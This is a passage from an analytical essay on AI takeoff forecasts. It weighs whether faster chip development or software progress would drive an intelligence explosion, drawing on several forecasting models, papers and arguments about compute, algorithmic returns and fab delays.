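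The project replaced this with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which compute grows along a path the forecasters choose in advance. Accounting for the compute needed for experiments delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another year. The forecast therefore depends on the supply of chips, even though AI can't change that supply in the model.

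Another sign of this appears in an exchange below the announcement. A reader changed one of the model's settings, and the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's developers tested several settings and concluded that they mattered mostly because they delayed the start of this period to around 2040, when the model assumes compute grows more slowly.

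Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the results by hand for what the model leaves out. He raises the chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI could automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because researchers could shift to work that needs less compute. Chip gains therefore account for only part of the increase of 17 percentage points. For superintelligence within one year, he raises the chance only from 26% to 30%.

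Lifland thinks a year might be long enough for hardware automation to make a substantial difference. With current delays, only new recipes in fabs that are already running could add chips that quickly, and the measured gains from those recipes amount to days or weeks of progress. His adjustment is more plausible over three years, or if much more capable AI shortens the delays.

The sooner AI automates coding, the less time there is for better chips to affect AI development. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project later shortened its timelines slightly again. If AI started designing a new chip in mid-2028, no model trained on that chip would be finished before autumn 2030, even using the shortest delay estimate in the earlier table (27 months).

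METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also takes compute as a fixed input, along with human labour. AI speeds up software research in this model but has no effect on chips.

### Two papers on intelligence explosions

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) leave hardware out of their main analysis. They argue that a company can use a better AI model in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware typically depends on years of manufacturing and construction. They mention AI-designed chips and robots in chip factories only as developments that would make an intelligence explosion more likely. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on improvements in chips, though such improvements could strengthen it.

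Ord's analysis gives no dates, but it shows how delays in chipmaking affect an accelerating loop. He contrasts research on better training, which takes months, with designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which takes decades. He also describes a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers work twice as fast whenever chips become twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

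The result is very different if a round can't take less than nine months, which is within the earlier estimate for making, packaging and installing chips. The third doubling then finishes after 3.75 years, so after four years chips are eight times as fast as at the start, and their speed keeps doubling every nine months. That is still much faster than chips have ever improved, but progress no longer accelerates.

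### Do software or chips set the pace?

80,000 Hours divides forecasters into two camps. One expects AI to improve its own algorithms so quickly that an intelligence explosion takes 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots becoming important later. The other expects software progress to stall without more compute, so AI progress accelerates over 5 to 20 years as the economy builds more chips and robots.

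The best evidence for the software camp is its short delays and high estimated returns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, well before a chip designed during that period could help train a model. But in two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, and progress would slow down if r were that low.

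Estimates of recent progress have also moved in this camp's favour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) put yearly growth at 4.5-fold for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied 58% of the combined growth. With the newer figures of 2.5-fold for compute and sixfold for algorithms, its share is about a third. This doesn't show that software could keep up its pace without more chips, because the two sets of figures measure somewhat different things and researchers need compute to discover better algorithms.

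The chip camp's strongest argument is about those discoveries, because an algorithm that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also note that compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates of r cover. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

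The AI Futures Project's model partly supports this camp. Once AI does all the research, its main remaining advantage is better judgement about which experiments to run. If only this judgement improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings get faster in only 38% of the simulations. In many of the others, the company needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

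80,000 Hours adds an economic argument. Leading AI companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so more chips seem to bring in more than enough money to buy the next, larger batch. At the midpoints of those ranges, revenue doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of compute. But algorithms also improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, revenue doubled only about 0.6 times for each doubling of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The loop from chips to revenue to more chips may therefore depend on continued progress in software.

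The chip camp could also be right about the importance of compute even if AI doesn't speed up chipmaking. If software progress stalls without more chips and AI can't make the chip supply grow faster, AI progress slows to the pace at which companies can finance and build fabs. A chip loop can drive the acceleration only if AI also raises that pace, either by earning the money for more fabs or by designing and building them.

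The disagreement about software depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI may find better ways to do it. AI companies could test this by ranking a set of new algorithms in small models, repeating the comparison at increasing sizes, and checking how often the ranking changes. If researchers can still use small models to identify the best algorithms as the largest models grow, a company could make a lot of progress with the chips it already has. If small tests become less reliable, it will need more chips for each further round of improvement.
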